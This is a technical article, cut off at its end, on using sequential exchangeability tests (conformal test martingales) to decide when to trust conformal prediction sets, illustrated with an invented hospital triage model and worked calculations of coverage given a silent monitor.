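# Trusting a conformal calibration only while a shift test stays silent

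## Calibration, exchangeability and the test that watches for a shift

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers, with a stated probability that the set contains the true one. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it needs new cases to resemble the older ones used to calibrate it. After deployment, this can stop being true without anyone noticing. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging scanner. Since the true answers arrive late or never, a drop in accuracy can stay hidden for a long time.

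A common safeguard is to trust the calibration until a sequential test raises an alarm. The test examines cases as they come in and raises the alarm once they stop looking like the old ones. It goes back to *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (2003) by Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, who devised betting schemes that are fair while the data are exchangeable, as conformal prediction requires, and whose capital can grow large when they are not. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed running such schemes alongside a trained model to decide when it needs retraining.

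The example throughout is an invented hospital whose emergency department sees 200 patients a day. A triage model gives each patient a probability for each of five urgency levels, from 1 (immediate) to 5 (can wait). The nurse sees a set of levels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Senior clinicians review one case in ten and record the level the patient actually needed. This level, called the label, arrives 14 days after the visit. Before launch, the hospital had 1,000 labelled cases that were not used to train the model.

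### From 1,000 old cases to a prediction set

The hospital uses split conformal prediction, the variant that keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. It starts with a score that increases as the model's output fits the true answer less well. Here the score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true level. If a patient needed level 2 and the model gave that level a probability of 0.55, the score is 0.45.

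The hospital computes this score for all 1,000 calibration cases and sorts the results. It then chooses a miscoverage level α, the proportion of cases in which it will accept a prediction set that leaves out the true answer. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is the 901st, since ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈900.9⌉ = 901. Suppose this score is 0.82. The set for a new patient then contains every level that would score 0.82 or less, meaning every level with a probability of at least 0.18. If the model gives the five levels probabilities of 0.02, 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.03, the nurse sees levels 2 and 3.

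The 90% figure depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, old and new together, is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list, such as a shuffled stack of patient records. If the 1,000 calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true level exactly when the new score is in one of the first 901 places, which has probability 901/1,001, or just over 0.90. The formula uses n + 1 because the new patient counts as one of the ranked cases. Coverage (the probability that the set contains the true answer) is the same for a bad model, but its sets are larger.

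The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the new patient and the calibration set. Coverage can therefore be well below 90% among elderly patients, for example, if it is high enough among others to make up the difference. It can also fall below 90% because of an unlucky calibration set, which matters a good deal here because the hospital has only one such set and must rely on it.

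If the cases are independent draws and the scores are continuous, we can calculate exactly how much luck is involved. We replace each calibration score with the fraction of all future patients who would score below it. These fractions are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage the hospital will actually get is the 901st smallest of the 1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that an order statistic of this kind follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.0095.

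The realised coverage has about a 48% chance of being below 0.90 and about a 2% chance of being below 0.88. At 0.88, the hospital would see 24 misses a day instead of the planned 20, even without a shift. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can raise its threshold from the 901st smallest score to the 916th, which makes the sets somewhat larger. The Beta calculation behind these figures requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

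### Betting against uniform ranks

To test exchangeability, the monitor turns each new labelled case into a conformal p-value, which is the rank of its score among the reference scores, with ties broken at random. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) defines the calculation, which adds the number of scores greater than the new one to θ times the number equal to it (including the new score itself), then divides the result by the total number of scores. θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If 31 of the 1,000 calibration scores exceed the first new patient's score and θ is 0.4, the p-value is 31.4/1,001, or about 0.03. A small p-value means the model handled the case unusually badly. While the reference scores are still the original 1,000, a miss is the same as a p-value below about 0.1.

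Under exchangeability the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the monitor bets that they are not. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each new case by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where the monitor fixes ε before it sees p. A negative ε makes money on small p-values and a positive ε on large ones. The game is fair, because a uniform p averages 0.5 and the multiplier therefore averages 1 whatever ε may be. (ε has to stay between −2 and 2, or wealth could become negative.) With ε = −1 the multiplier is simply 1.5 − p. The table follows five labelled patients.

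| Case | p-value | Multiplier (ε = −1) | Wealth (ε = −1) | Wealth (Simple Jumper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 1.60 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 2.21 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 2.29 | 1.16 |

Two of the five cases were misses, compared with the 0.5 expected under the calibration, but the wealth has risen only to 2.29. By the rule of thumb that Vovk borrows from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a value between 1 and about 3.2 is hardly worth mentioning as evidence, which seems right for five patients.

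The last column shows a strategy that Vovk and colleagues call the Simple Jumper. A bettor with ε = −1 has to know in advance that trouble will show up as small p-values. The Simple Jumper instead splits its wealth equally between ε = −1, ε = 0 and ε = +1, and before each new case it redistributes 1% of the total evenly among them. Whichever bet is doing well comes to dominate the total. Because of this hedge, the Simple Jumper has less wealth at the start than the bettor with ε = −1 (1.16 against 2.29 in the table).

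A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value, and the wealth from fair bets on conformal p-values is called a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, if the bets are fair and the wealth starts at 1 and never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. For example, if the bettor stops on first reaching 20, the average final wealth still cannot exceed 1. But if the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, those outcomes alone would push the average above 1.

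The hospital therefore sets a false-alarm budget δ, the highest probability it will accept that the monitor ever alarms when nothing has shifted. With δ = 0.05, the monitor alarms when wealth reaches 1/δ = 20. The 5% limit covers the monitor's entire run, which makes it attractive for a system that may run for years. An ordinary 5% test repeated on thirty independent days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

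Vovk reports a conformal test martingale that bets against exchangeability on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a standard dataset whose digits are not exchangeable. Its final wealth was 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order and 0.0142 after they were randomly shuffled.

### A growing pool or a fixed reference set

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before it. Whether the bets meet this condition depends on which cases the monitor ranks each new case against.

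In a growing pool, every labelled case joins the reference scores once the monitor has ranked it, so patient 1,001 is ranked against 1,000 others, patient 1,002 against 1,001, and so on. Under exchangeability the resulting p-values are independent, even though they share so much data. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why. The p-value of patient 1,002 depends on which cases are in the pool but not on the order in which they arrived. The p-value of patient 1,001 depends only on that order, because it is determined by which of the first 1,001 cases came last. Since the order is a random shuffle whatever the pool contains, neither p-value carries information about the other.

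If the monitor instead ranks every new patient against the same original 1,000, the p-values are dependent, because they all depend on which 1,000 cases happened to be drawn. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) derives the exact form of the dependence. The n reference scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 slots. If nothing has shifted, the t-th new case falls in a given slot with probability (1 + the number of earlier new cases in that slot)/(n + t). Suppose that, without any shift, 20 of the first 100 new patients landed in the top 100 slots, where about ten would be expected. The next patient then lands there with probability (100 + 20)/(1,000 + 101), or 10.9%, because the early patients are evidence that the 1,000 calibration cases contained too few high scores.

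Realised coverage varies between calibration sets, following a Beta distribution, but stays fixed for any one set. If a hospital's calibration set has a realised coverage of 0.88, it will produce 12% misses for as long as the hospital uses it. A betting test that adapts ε to past p-values can detect the resulting deviation from uniformity and accumulate evidence against exchangeability even when no shift has occurred, so the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds. Liu and colleagues warn of this inflation. Corrections for a fixed reference set exist, but they somewhat reduce power (the probability of catching a real shift).

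The growing pool has its own weakness, because after a shift the new kind of patient enters it and begins to look normal. With 20 labels a day and a shift at launch, the pool holds as many new-style cases as old ones after 50 days of labels. The p-values drift back towards uniform, which is why *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes the signal as transient. Vovk and colleagues saw this effect when they trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then applied them to red ones. In one run the wealth climbed for roughly 900 red wines and then stopped growing.

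The growing pool is the simpler choice for the hospital because the 5% limit then holds without any correction. Only the monitor uses the pool. The threshold for the prediction sets stays at 0.82, the value calculated from the first 1,000 cases.

### The gate

The gate is the rule that the hospital relies on the calibration only while the monitor has not raised an alarm. In daily use, the hospital applies this rule repeatedly.

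1. The model produces prediction sets for the day's 200 patients with the fixed threshold.
2. The hospital draws 20 of these patients at random for review.
3. When their labels arrive 14 days later, the monitor scores each case, ranks it in the pool, updates the wealth and adds the score to the pool.
4. If the wealth has never reached 20, the nurses keep using the sets. Once it has, they stop relying on them, and somebody has to decide what to do next.

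The random draw in the second step is easy to get wrong. If reviewers pick the patients who worry them, the labelled cases will be harder than the calibration cases, and the monitor will raise an alarm because of how the reviewers chose. Vovk and colleagues distinguish the stream of cases a model is used on from the stream fed to the test, and they warn against breaking exchangeability in the test stream for irrelevant reasons. One remedy they suggest is to add new cases in shuffled batches. In the hospital, shuffling a whole week's cases together would keep the ordinary difference between Saturdays and Tuesdays from counting as a shift.

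Because of the delay in the third step, even a monitor that could detect a shift from a single case would detect it two weeks late. At any moment, about 2,800 patients have received prediction sets in the previous two weeks, and none of their labels have come back yet.

A hospital could avoid the wait by monitoring the inputs, for example the model's confidence in each patient, as Liu and colleagues do with other data. This would give it 200 cases a day with no delay. But the inputs can change without affecting coverage, and the right level of urgency for a given set of symptoms can change while the inputs look the same. In the wine experiment, the quickest alarms came from a score that ignored the labels and measured only how far each wine lay from the nearest training example. Vovk and colleagues point out that a model may be robust to a moderate shift of this kind, in which case there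 is no reason to retrain.

On the fourth step, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for such monitoring, treats an alarm as accumulated evidence of change and leaves the response, whether retraining or recalibration, as a separate design choice. In the schemes of Vovk and colleagues, an alarm leads to retraining. The gate also has the nurse take silence as permission to go on believing the 90%, an interpretation that their schemes do not need.

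### A limit on false alarms only

Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm, but not the probability of missing a real shift. Vovk calls control of false alarms validity and the ability to detect shifts efficiency. The test's construction guarantees validity. Efficiency depends on the learning algorithm behind the scores, and nobody can guarantee it in general.

A monitor can meet the false-alarm guarantee without being able to detect a shift. If it sets ε = 0 for every patient, its wealth stays at 1, so it never raises an alarm. Its false-alarm probability is therefore zero, which is within the 5% budget, but a gate built on it would not protect patients from any shift.

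Monitors that do bet can take very different amounts of time to detect the same shift. Vovk and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 white wines, continued with 1,000 red ones, and counted the red wines that passed before the alarm, in 1,000 simulations for each of ten scores. The alarm threshold was 100, so every version had the same 1% limit on false alarms. The median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed prediction error of a neural network, and 720 when it was the absolute error of support vector regression, another standard method. With the second score, at least about a quarter of the runs went through all the red wines without an alarm. At the hospital's 20 labels a day, collecting 55 cases takes about three days and collecting 720 takes 36, in addition to the fortnight's wait.

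A long quiet period delays detection further, because a bettor who keeps betting in a fair game slowly goes broke. The Simple Jumper's median wealth after a million cases without a shift was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. The decline is close to steady on a logarithmic scale, so after one year without a shift, with 7,300 labels, the hospital's monitor would typically have wealth of about 10⁻¹²·⁶. A shift in the second year would have to multiply that by nearly 10¹⁴ to raise an alarm. Some procedures instead measure growth from the lowest point reached so far. They react faster after a quiet period, but they guarantee only a long average time to the first false alarm, which is weaker than guaranteeing a small probability that one ever occurs.

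This kind of bet misses some shifts. The multiplier 1 + ε(p − 0.5) responds only to the average p-value, so it gains nothing when p-values spread towards both ends at once. Kuang and Xia give the example of a bell curve that widens around an unchanged centre, and they construct a second bet for such cases. *Exchangeability Tests*, in the documentation for the conformal prediction library MAPIE, recommends combining several tests because no single one is good at detecting every violation.

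In the hospital, this could happen if a new referral scheme sent in more patients who are very easy to classify and more who are very hard. If 15% of the p-values now fall below 0.1, 15% fall above 0.9, and the rest are spread evenly in between, the average p-value is still 0.5. Misses rise from 20 to 30 a day, but the monitor's bets earn nothing on average.

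## Deciding which coverage claim a silent monitor supports

After three months without an alarm, the hospital may want to state in writing that its prediction sets still cover 90% of patients. Whether that claim is justified depends on what the hospital is willing to assume about those patients and on which cases determine the threshold.

The calibration limits P(miss), which is averaged over all possible runs, including those in which the monitor alarmed. But the nurses use the sets only in runs where the monitor stayed silent, so the hospital needs a limit on P(miss | silence), the probability of a miss given that silence.

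### Exchangeable patients and a threshold from the pool

Suppose that nothing has shifted and that the hospital recomputes the threshold from the whole pool whenever labels come in, instead of keeping it at 0.82. With m labelled cases in the pool, the threshold is the ⌈0.9(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score. Conditioning on the monitor's silence then leaves coverage exactly the same.

The argument extends the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues that p-values from a growing pool are independent. Suppose someone knows which m cases are in the pool and everything about all later patients, but not the order in which the m cases arrived.

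1. Under exchangeability, every arrival order of the m cases is still equally probable for this person. The last arrival is equally likely to be any of them, so its p-value is uniform.
2. Now tell the person which case arrived last. This settles the last p-value, apart from the tie-breaking number θ, which is independent of everything else. The other m − 1 cases are still in random order, so the p-value of the case before it is uniform too, whatever the last one was.
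3. Repeat this step back to case 1,001. Given the contents of the pool and all later patients, the monitor's p-values are independent and uniform.
4. The monitor computes its wealth from these p-values alone. Whether the wealth has ever reached 20 is therefore independent of the pool's contents and of all later patients.
5. Whether the next set misses depends only on the pool's contents, which determine the threshold, and on the next patient. Hence P(miss | silence) = P(miss), which is at most 0.1.

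Delayed labels do not invalidate the result, because the argument treats all later patients as known from the start, including those whose labels have not come back. A shorter argument uses the definition in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), where the prediction set contains all labels whose p-value would exceed α. A miss then occurs when the next p-value is α or less, and that p-value is independent of the earlier ones.

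The smallest case has one calibration patient, one monitored patient and one new patient, with scores 1, 2 and 3 in some order. All six orders are equally likely. The monitor alarms when the monitored patient's score is higher than the calibration patient's. The table compares a threshold equal to the larger of the two scores in the pool with a threshold that stays at the calibration patient's score.

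| Scores in order of arrival | Monitor | Third patient, pool threshold | Third patient, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | alarm | miss | miss |
| 1, 3, 2 | alarm | covered | miss |
| 2, 3, 1 | alarm | covered | covered |
| 2, 1, 3 | silent | miss | miss |
| 3, 1, 2 | silent | covered | covered |
| 3, 2, 1 | silent | covered | covered |

With the pool threshold, one set in three misses whether the monitor is silent or alarms. The same happens in the hospital. If patients are exchangeable, the sets cover equally well before and after a false alarm, so silence is not evidence of coverage. The 90% depends entirely on exchangeability, and the hospital installed the monitor because it was unsure of that assumption.

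### Exchangeable patients and a fixed threshold

The last step of the argument fails in the hospital's actual setup, where the threshold stays at 0.82. That threshold depends on which cases were among the first 1,000, and so on the order of arrival, which also determines the monitor's p-values. In the last column of the table, half of all sets miss, but only one in three misses when the monitor is silent. If the monitor instead alarmed when the second score was lower than the first, two in three would miss when it was silent.

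The formula of Kuang and Xia for a single slot, added up over the top 100 slots, shows how much the past matters. If M of the earlier monitored cases were misses, the t-th monitored case is a miss with probability

(100 + M)/(1,000 + t).

After 50 days of labels, or 1,000 monitored cases, a hospital that has counted 120 misses should expect the next set to miss with probability 11.0% (220/2,001). If it has counted 80, the probability is 9.0%. The monitor's silence affects this probability only through what it implies about M, the number of misses. A monitor that bets on small p-values tends to raise false alarms in runs with many misses, so its silent runs contain fewer misses than average. The opposite is true of a monitor that bets on large p-values, and the Simple Jumper bets on both small and large ones.

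A hospital could simulate the balance for its own monitor. It can also use a bound that holds for every monitor and needs no independence:

P(miss | silence) = P(miss and silence)/P(silence) ≤ P(miss)/P(silence) ≤ α/(1 − δ).

The probability that the monitor is silent and the set misses is at most the overall miss probability α. A monitor with false-alarm budget δ is silent with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of a miss given silence is at most α/(1 − δ). For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, which means 21 misses a day instead of 20. The bound is very pessimistic, because reaching it would require every false alarm to come in a run where the next set would have covered the true level. But the pessimism adds only one miss a day, and for a fixed calibration set this is the bound to use.

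The derivation doesn't use p-values, so it also applies to a monitor of the inputs, or to a committee that meets monthly, as long as the total probability of a false alarm is at most δ. A hospital that runs two monitors, each with a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, and trusts its prediction sets only while both are silent should use δ = 0.10, which gives a bound of 11.1%. Procedures that guarantee only a long average time to the first false alarm provide no δ for the whole run, because their probability of a false alarm can approach 1 as the run continues, making the bound useless.

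*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that ranks cases against a fixed reference set, to avoid the dilution that occurs in a growing pool after a shift. As Kuang and Xia describe it, the guarantee limits false alarms for most calibration sets, which does not by itself imply the same limit on average over all of them. If one calibration set in twenty may break a 5% limit, the overall probability of a false alarm could be as high as 10%, and the hospital should again use 11.1%.

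Kuang and Xia prove that if a monitor's false-alarm probability is at most 5% for every calibration set and every distribution, it also detects every shift with probability at most 5%, which makes it useless. This is because no calibration set can rule out a distribution that is almost identical to the shifted one but puts a tiny probability on exactly the 1,000 calibration cases. Such a distribution could have produced both the calibration set and the new patients.

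The 10.5% is therefore an average over calibration sets, like the original 90%, and silence does not lower the miss rate for an unlucky set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that p-values sharing a calibration set are independent given that set. So if patients are independent draws and the calibration set is fixed, earlier patients carry no information about the next one, and the miss rate is the same with or without an alarm.

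The bound also applies only to a patient picked in advance, such as the 5,000th after launch. If a hospital waits until it has counted unusually many misses and then asks about the next patient, it has to use the formula with M, which can give more than 10.5% even while the monitor is silent.

### A shift that begins with the next patient

Both results so far assume that nothing has shifted, even at the next patient. The hospital would most like to claim that while the monitor is silent, each new set misses with probability at most 10%, whatever may be changing. Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that no useful procedure can guarantee this.

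Fang distinguishes the realised miss, which is 1 if a set misses and 0 if it does not, from the true miss rate, which is the probability that the set misses given all earlier data and the inputs of the new case. Nobody observes the true miss rate, but the goal is to keep it at or below α for every set at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Proposition 3.1 in Fang's paper concerns predictions of a real number. Given any process that generates data and any time t* at which a shift might occur, the shifted process matches the original through the inputs of case t*, but may differ in the answer to that case and in everything afterwards. The only assumption about the procedure is that its prediction set at t* is bounded with probability 1 under the original process. Then for any ε between 0 and 1, some shifted process has a true miss rate at t* of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least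 1 − ε.

Because the set is bounded, there is a number K such that the set lies between −K and K with probability at least 1 − ε. Let the answer at t* come from a bell curve centred so far away that it falls between −K and K with probability at most ε. The procedure builds its set from data that are the same in both processes, so the set doesn't change, and it contains the new answer with probability at most 2ε.

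Adding a monitor to Fang's proposition changes the result little. Whether the monitor has alarmed by t* also depends only on earlier data, so it is equally likely to stay silent in both processes. If the original process is exchangeable, the probability of silence is at least 95%. The set can lie outside the range from −K to K in at most a fraction ε/0.95 of the silent runs. With ε = 0.01, the probability of a miss given silence is at least (1 − 0.01/0.95) × 0.99, or about 98%.

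The hospital predicts one of only five levels, but after a shift the true level can still be one that the prediction set leaves out. The only set guaranteed to contain the true level after any shift is the set of all five, which is no help to the nurse. In Fang's setting, the only set with that guarantee is the whole real line.

A real shift can go undetected without being adversarial. Prinster and colleagues describe a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. A new microbial strain then appears that is especially severe in children. These children may look the same to the model as the previous month's, but their risk is different. In the triage example, the monitor is exactly as likely to stay silent after such a change as if nothing had happened, until the first labels from after the change arrive. The impossibility therefore applies to two weeks of patients at a time,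 as well as to the single next patient.

A guarantee that assumes nothing about shifts has to hold for the worst one, so the proposition counts against the claim even though nobody expects the answers to leave every set overnight. To claim more, the hospital has to assume some limits on the shifts that can occur. Fang cites earlier work that controls every set when the data are independent draws from one distribution, or when the ratio of the new distribution to the old one is known. In practice that ratio is rarely known, and estimating it introduces errors that break the guarantee. Fang instead controls averages of the true miss rate, which a single bad set can raise only a little. The value of silence when a shift is already under way has to be calculated separately, and it depends on the monitor's power.

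### A monitor that counts misses

A hospital may prefer to count misses directly and raise an alarm whenever 18 or more of the latest 100 labelled cases are misses. If cases are independent and the true miss rate is 10%, any given 100 cases have about a 1% chance of including at least 18 misses. If the alarm stays silent, no run of 100 labelled cases has contained more than 17 misses. This is certain even if the distribution has shifted, because it only describes the labels.

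Anything beyond that needs an additional argument. First, the labelled cases may include unusually few misses by chance. If the true miss rate on some day is 15%, the 20 labelled patients should produce three misses on average, but there is a 40% chance that they produce two or fewer, making the observed coverage 90% or higher.

Fang's simulations show that this difference between realised and true rates matters even over long runs. One method tested was adaptive conformal inference, which makes its sets more cautious after a miss and less cautious after a success. With a 5% target, it kept the realised average miss rate close to 5%, but the true average exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run. Inferring true miss rates from a count of realised misses requires adding a margin for chance.

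The count also covers only one patient in ten, because 1,000 patients receive prediction sets in the five days it takes to collect 100 labels. If 150 of those sets miss, a random draw of 100 still contains 17 misses or fewer about three times out of four. If the reviewers choose whom to review, the count loses even this weak connection to the number of misses among all 1,000 patients.

Finally, the newest label is two weeks old. A count of past misses bounds the next patient's risk only if the hospital assumes that conditions have stayed roughly the same since then. Fang's proposition applies to counters as well as martingales.

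A silent counter provides some information about misses, which a silent conformal test martingale may not. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports 50 runs of such martingales under label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the cases within each class stay the same. When the shift was present from the start of the stream, the martingales did not grow, because the test checks only whether the data are exchangeable with one another. They were, even though they differed from the training data. Detection improved when the shift came shortly after deployment, but only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

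The hospital partly avoids the first problem because its pool starts with the 1,000 cases from before launch. If the pool had started empty, the model could have been wrong from the first day while the monitor stayed silent for years.

### Coverage loss and the distance between distributions

A more modest claim would allow for some shift and limit how much coverage is lost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound of this kind without any assumption about the data. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

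Write the hospital's scores as a list of 1,001, with the new patient in the last place. For each calibration case i, let TVᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of this list and that of the list after the new patient and case i have swapped places. The bound is

P(miss) ≤ α + (TV₁ + … + TV₁₀₀₀)/1,001.

The proof uses the fact that the set misses exactly when the new patient's score is among the top 100 of the 1,001. If we swap the new patient with case i, this event becomes "the score in place i is among the top 100". The swap changes the probability of any event by at most TVᵢ, so P(miss) is at most TVᵢ plus the probability that the score in place i was among the top 100 before the swap. This is true for every i, and the new patient's own place needs no swap. We can therefore average the bound over all 1,001 places. Exactly 100 of them hold a top-100 score, so these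 probabilities average 100/1,001, which is just under α. The average of the distances is the second term of the bound.

If the patients are exchangeable, every TVᵢ is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds. For independent patients, Barber and colleagues show that TVᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new patient. At d = 0.02, this allows a miss rate of about 14%. A simpler argument gives 12% in the hospital's case. The threshold depends only on the calibration cases, so replacing an old-style patient with a new-style one can raise the probability of exceeding it by at most d.

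The bound is sound, but to use it the hospital must know d or an upper limit on it. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless if the distance is large. They advise using it when there is prior knowledge about the kind of drift to expect, and leave open whether the data themselves could show that coverage is likely to hold.

A silent monitor does not show that the distance is small, because the monitor reacts only to the kinds of change it bets on. Kuang and Xia simulated their example of the widening bell curve with 1,000 calibration draws and new data with 1.5 times the spread. After 1,000 new observations, the methods that bet on the average rank had almost never detected the change, even though the total variation distance between the two curves is about 0.19. If these were the hospital's scores, the proportion above the old 90% threshold would rise from 10% to nearly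 20%, and daily misses would rise from 20 to 39.

Kuang and Xia's second kind of bet, which responds to spread, detected this change almost every time. But even a rich collection of tests cannot give a useful upper limit on the total variation distance for continuous data, as Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. Their result covers any method that takes a sample from each of two distributions and reports an upper limit on their total variation distance that is correct with 95% probability for every possible pair. If no single value has positive probability under both distributions, as with continuous data, the method must report the trivial limit of 1 at least 95% of the time, even if the distributions are identical and however large the samples are.

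Samples from continuous distributions never repeat a value, so they cannot rule out two distributions that have no values in common but interleave on a very fine scale. Suppose the twelfth decimal of the scores was always odd before a software update and is always even after it. The total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is 1, although the change has no practical effect on coverage. A test could check for this pattern, but there are endlessly many others, and no finite sample can exclude them all.

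A lower limit on the distance is much easier to obtain than an upper limit. If one specific event, such as a score above 0.82, has clearly become more common, the distance is at least as large as the change in its probability. An alarm can therefore help show that the distributions differ by at least some amount, but silence cannot show that they differ by less. Hore and Barber obtain useful upper limits after adding the same random noise to both samples, which blurs the fine detail. But blurring can only reduce the distance, so a small blurred distance does not give the hospital the d it needs for the coverage bound.

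For coverage, the hospital needs to know only the probability of a miss, not the total variation. It can estimate that probability from labelled cases, but it has to collect them for this purpose and can't rely on the absence of an alarm instead.

A shift can also be easy to detect and barely reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues describe a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which "yes" has probability 1/2 + ε at every even position and 1/2 − ε at every odd one, for some small ε. A long sequence of this kind is easy to distinguish from any exchangeable one, yet the coverage loss is at most 4ε. A monitor built to detect alternation would be right to alarm, even though the prediction sets would be almost as good as before.

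Giving recent cases more weight, which Barber and colleagues propose as a protection against drift, does not solve the problem either. Suppose that each case counts 1% less than the one after it, and that the last abrupt change happened k cases ago. If the cases are independent, the coverage loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is below 0.01 for k = 500 but about 0.6 for k = 50. The hospital would have to know k to use this bound, and it cannot learn from a silent monitor whether there has been a change, let alone when.

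### The claims side by side

The table uses the hospital's figures, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Claim while the monitor is silent | Assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The next set misses with probability at most 10% | Patients exchangeable, including the next one; ties broken at random; monitor and threshold both use the growing pool | True, and equally true after a false alarm |
| The next set misses with probability at most 10.5% | Patients exchangeable, including the next one; total false-alarm probability at most 5%; patient picked in advance | True for a fixed threshold, as an average over calibration sets |
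| Every new set misses with probability at most 10%, whatever shifts occur | None about the shift | False unless the sets are uninformative; a miss can be almost certain while silence has a probability of 95% |
| No 100 consecutive labelled cases contained more than 17 misses | The monitor is the counter described above | True by definition; no limit for unlabelled or future patients |
| The next set misses with probability at most 10% plus d | Calibration cases and next patient independent; calibration cases share one distribution, at most d from the next patient's in total variation | True if the hospital knows d from another source; silence does not provide it |

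## Correcting for the fact that only silent periods are trusted

No useful guarantee for the next patient holds against every possible shift, but a hospital can still ask how much less likely a shift is given that the monitor stayed silent. The answer depends on how common shifts are and how often the monitor detects them. It also depends on selection, because the nurses rely on the prediction sets only in periods that passed the monitor's test, and some of those periods passed by luck after a shift had happened.

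### The probability of a shift given silence

Let π be the probability, judged without looking at the monitor, that a shift has happened by a certain date. The monitor can be silent on that date in two ways. Either a shift has happened and the monitor has missed it, which has probability π(1 − power), or nothing has shifted and the monitor has raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − δ) if the monitor uses up its whole false-alarm budget. By Bayes' rule,

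P(shift | silence) = π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − δ)].

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a shift would happen in 200 of 1,000 hospitals like this one. If the monitor's power is 0.3, it would stay silent in 140 of these 200 and in 760 of the other 800. Of the 900 hospitals with silent monitors, 140 would have had a shift, or 15.6%. With a power of 0.95, this falls to 10 of 770, or 1.3%.

Suppose now that sets miss 10% of the time before a shift and 40% of the time after it. With the weak monitor, the miss rate given silence is 0.844 × 0.1 + 0.156 × 0.4, or about 0.147. With the strong one it is about 0.104. If the hospital had no monitor at all, it would be 0.16. In daily terms, the hospital should expect 32 misses without a monitor, 29 when the weak monitor is silent and 21 when the strong one is. (The calculation treats patients as independent draws.)

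| π | Miss rate without a monitor | P(shift given silence), power 0.3 | Miss rate given silence, power 0.3 | P(shift given silence), power 0.95 | Miss rate given silence, power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.5% | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 16.0% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 42.4% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 11.5% |

The monitor cannot provide π, so the hospital has to estimate it from experience, for example from how often new equipment, software or referral rules have changed its patients or their records. The monitor's silence multiplies the odds of a shift by (1 − power)/(1 − δ), which is 0.74 for the weak monitor and 0.05 for the strong one. For a monitor that never bets, power and δ are both zero, so the factor is 1 and its silence leaves the odds unchanged.

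Late labels limit how small the factor can get. Suppose that a shift, if there was one, is equally likely to have begun on any of the last 90 days. If it began in the last 14, no label from after the shift has arrived yet. Even a monitor that detects every older shift therefore has a power of only about 85%. With π = 0.2, the probability of a shift given silence is at least 3.7%, and the miss rate is at least 11.1%.

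Large shifts are also easier to catch than small ones, which a single figure for power doesn't show. Silence is therefore much better evidence against a large shift than against a small one. Suppose half of all shifts raise the miss rate to 40% and the monitor catches 95% of them, while the other half raise it to 20% and the monitor catches 30%. Then 14 of every 15 undetected shifts are small. The probability of a shift given silence is 9%, but the miss rate during silent periods is only 11%.

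### A record that looks better than the system

If the hospital counts the misses among all the labelled cases from periods in which it trusted the sets, the count will be too low, because it trusted those periods partly for having few misses. The hospital therefore cannot use this count to avoid these assumptions.

Suppose the hospital divides its labelled cases into blocks of 50, and the gate alarms if a block contains 10 or more misses. At the planned miss rate of 10%, about 2.5% of blocks set off a false alarm. If the true rate is 20%, the gate stays silent on 44% of blocks, and those blocks average 15% misses, five percentage points below the true rate.

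| True miss rate | Blocks that stay silent | Average miss rate in silent blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 44% | 15.0% |
| 30% | 4% | 16.5% |

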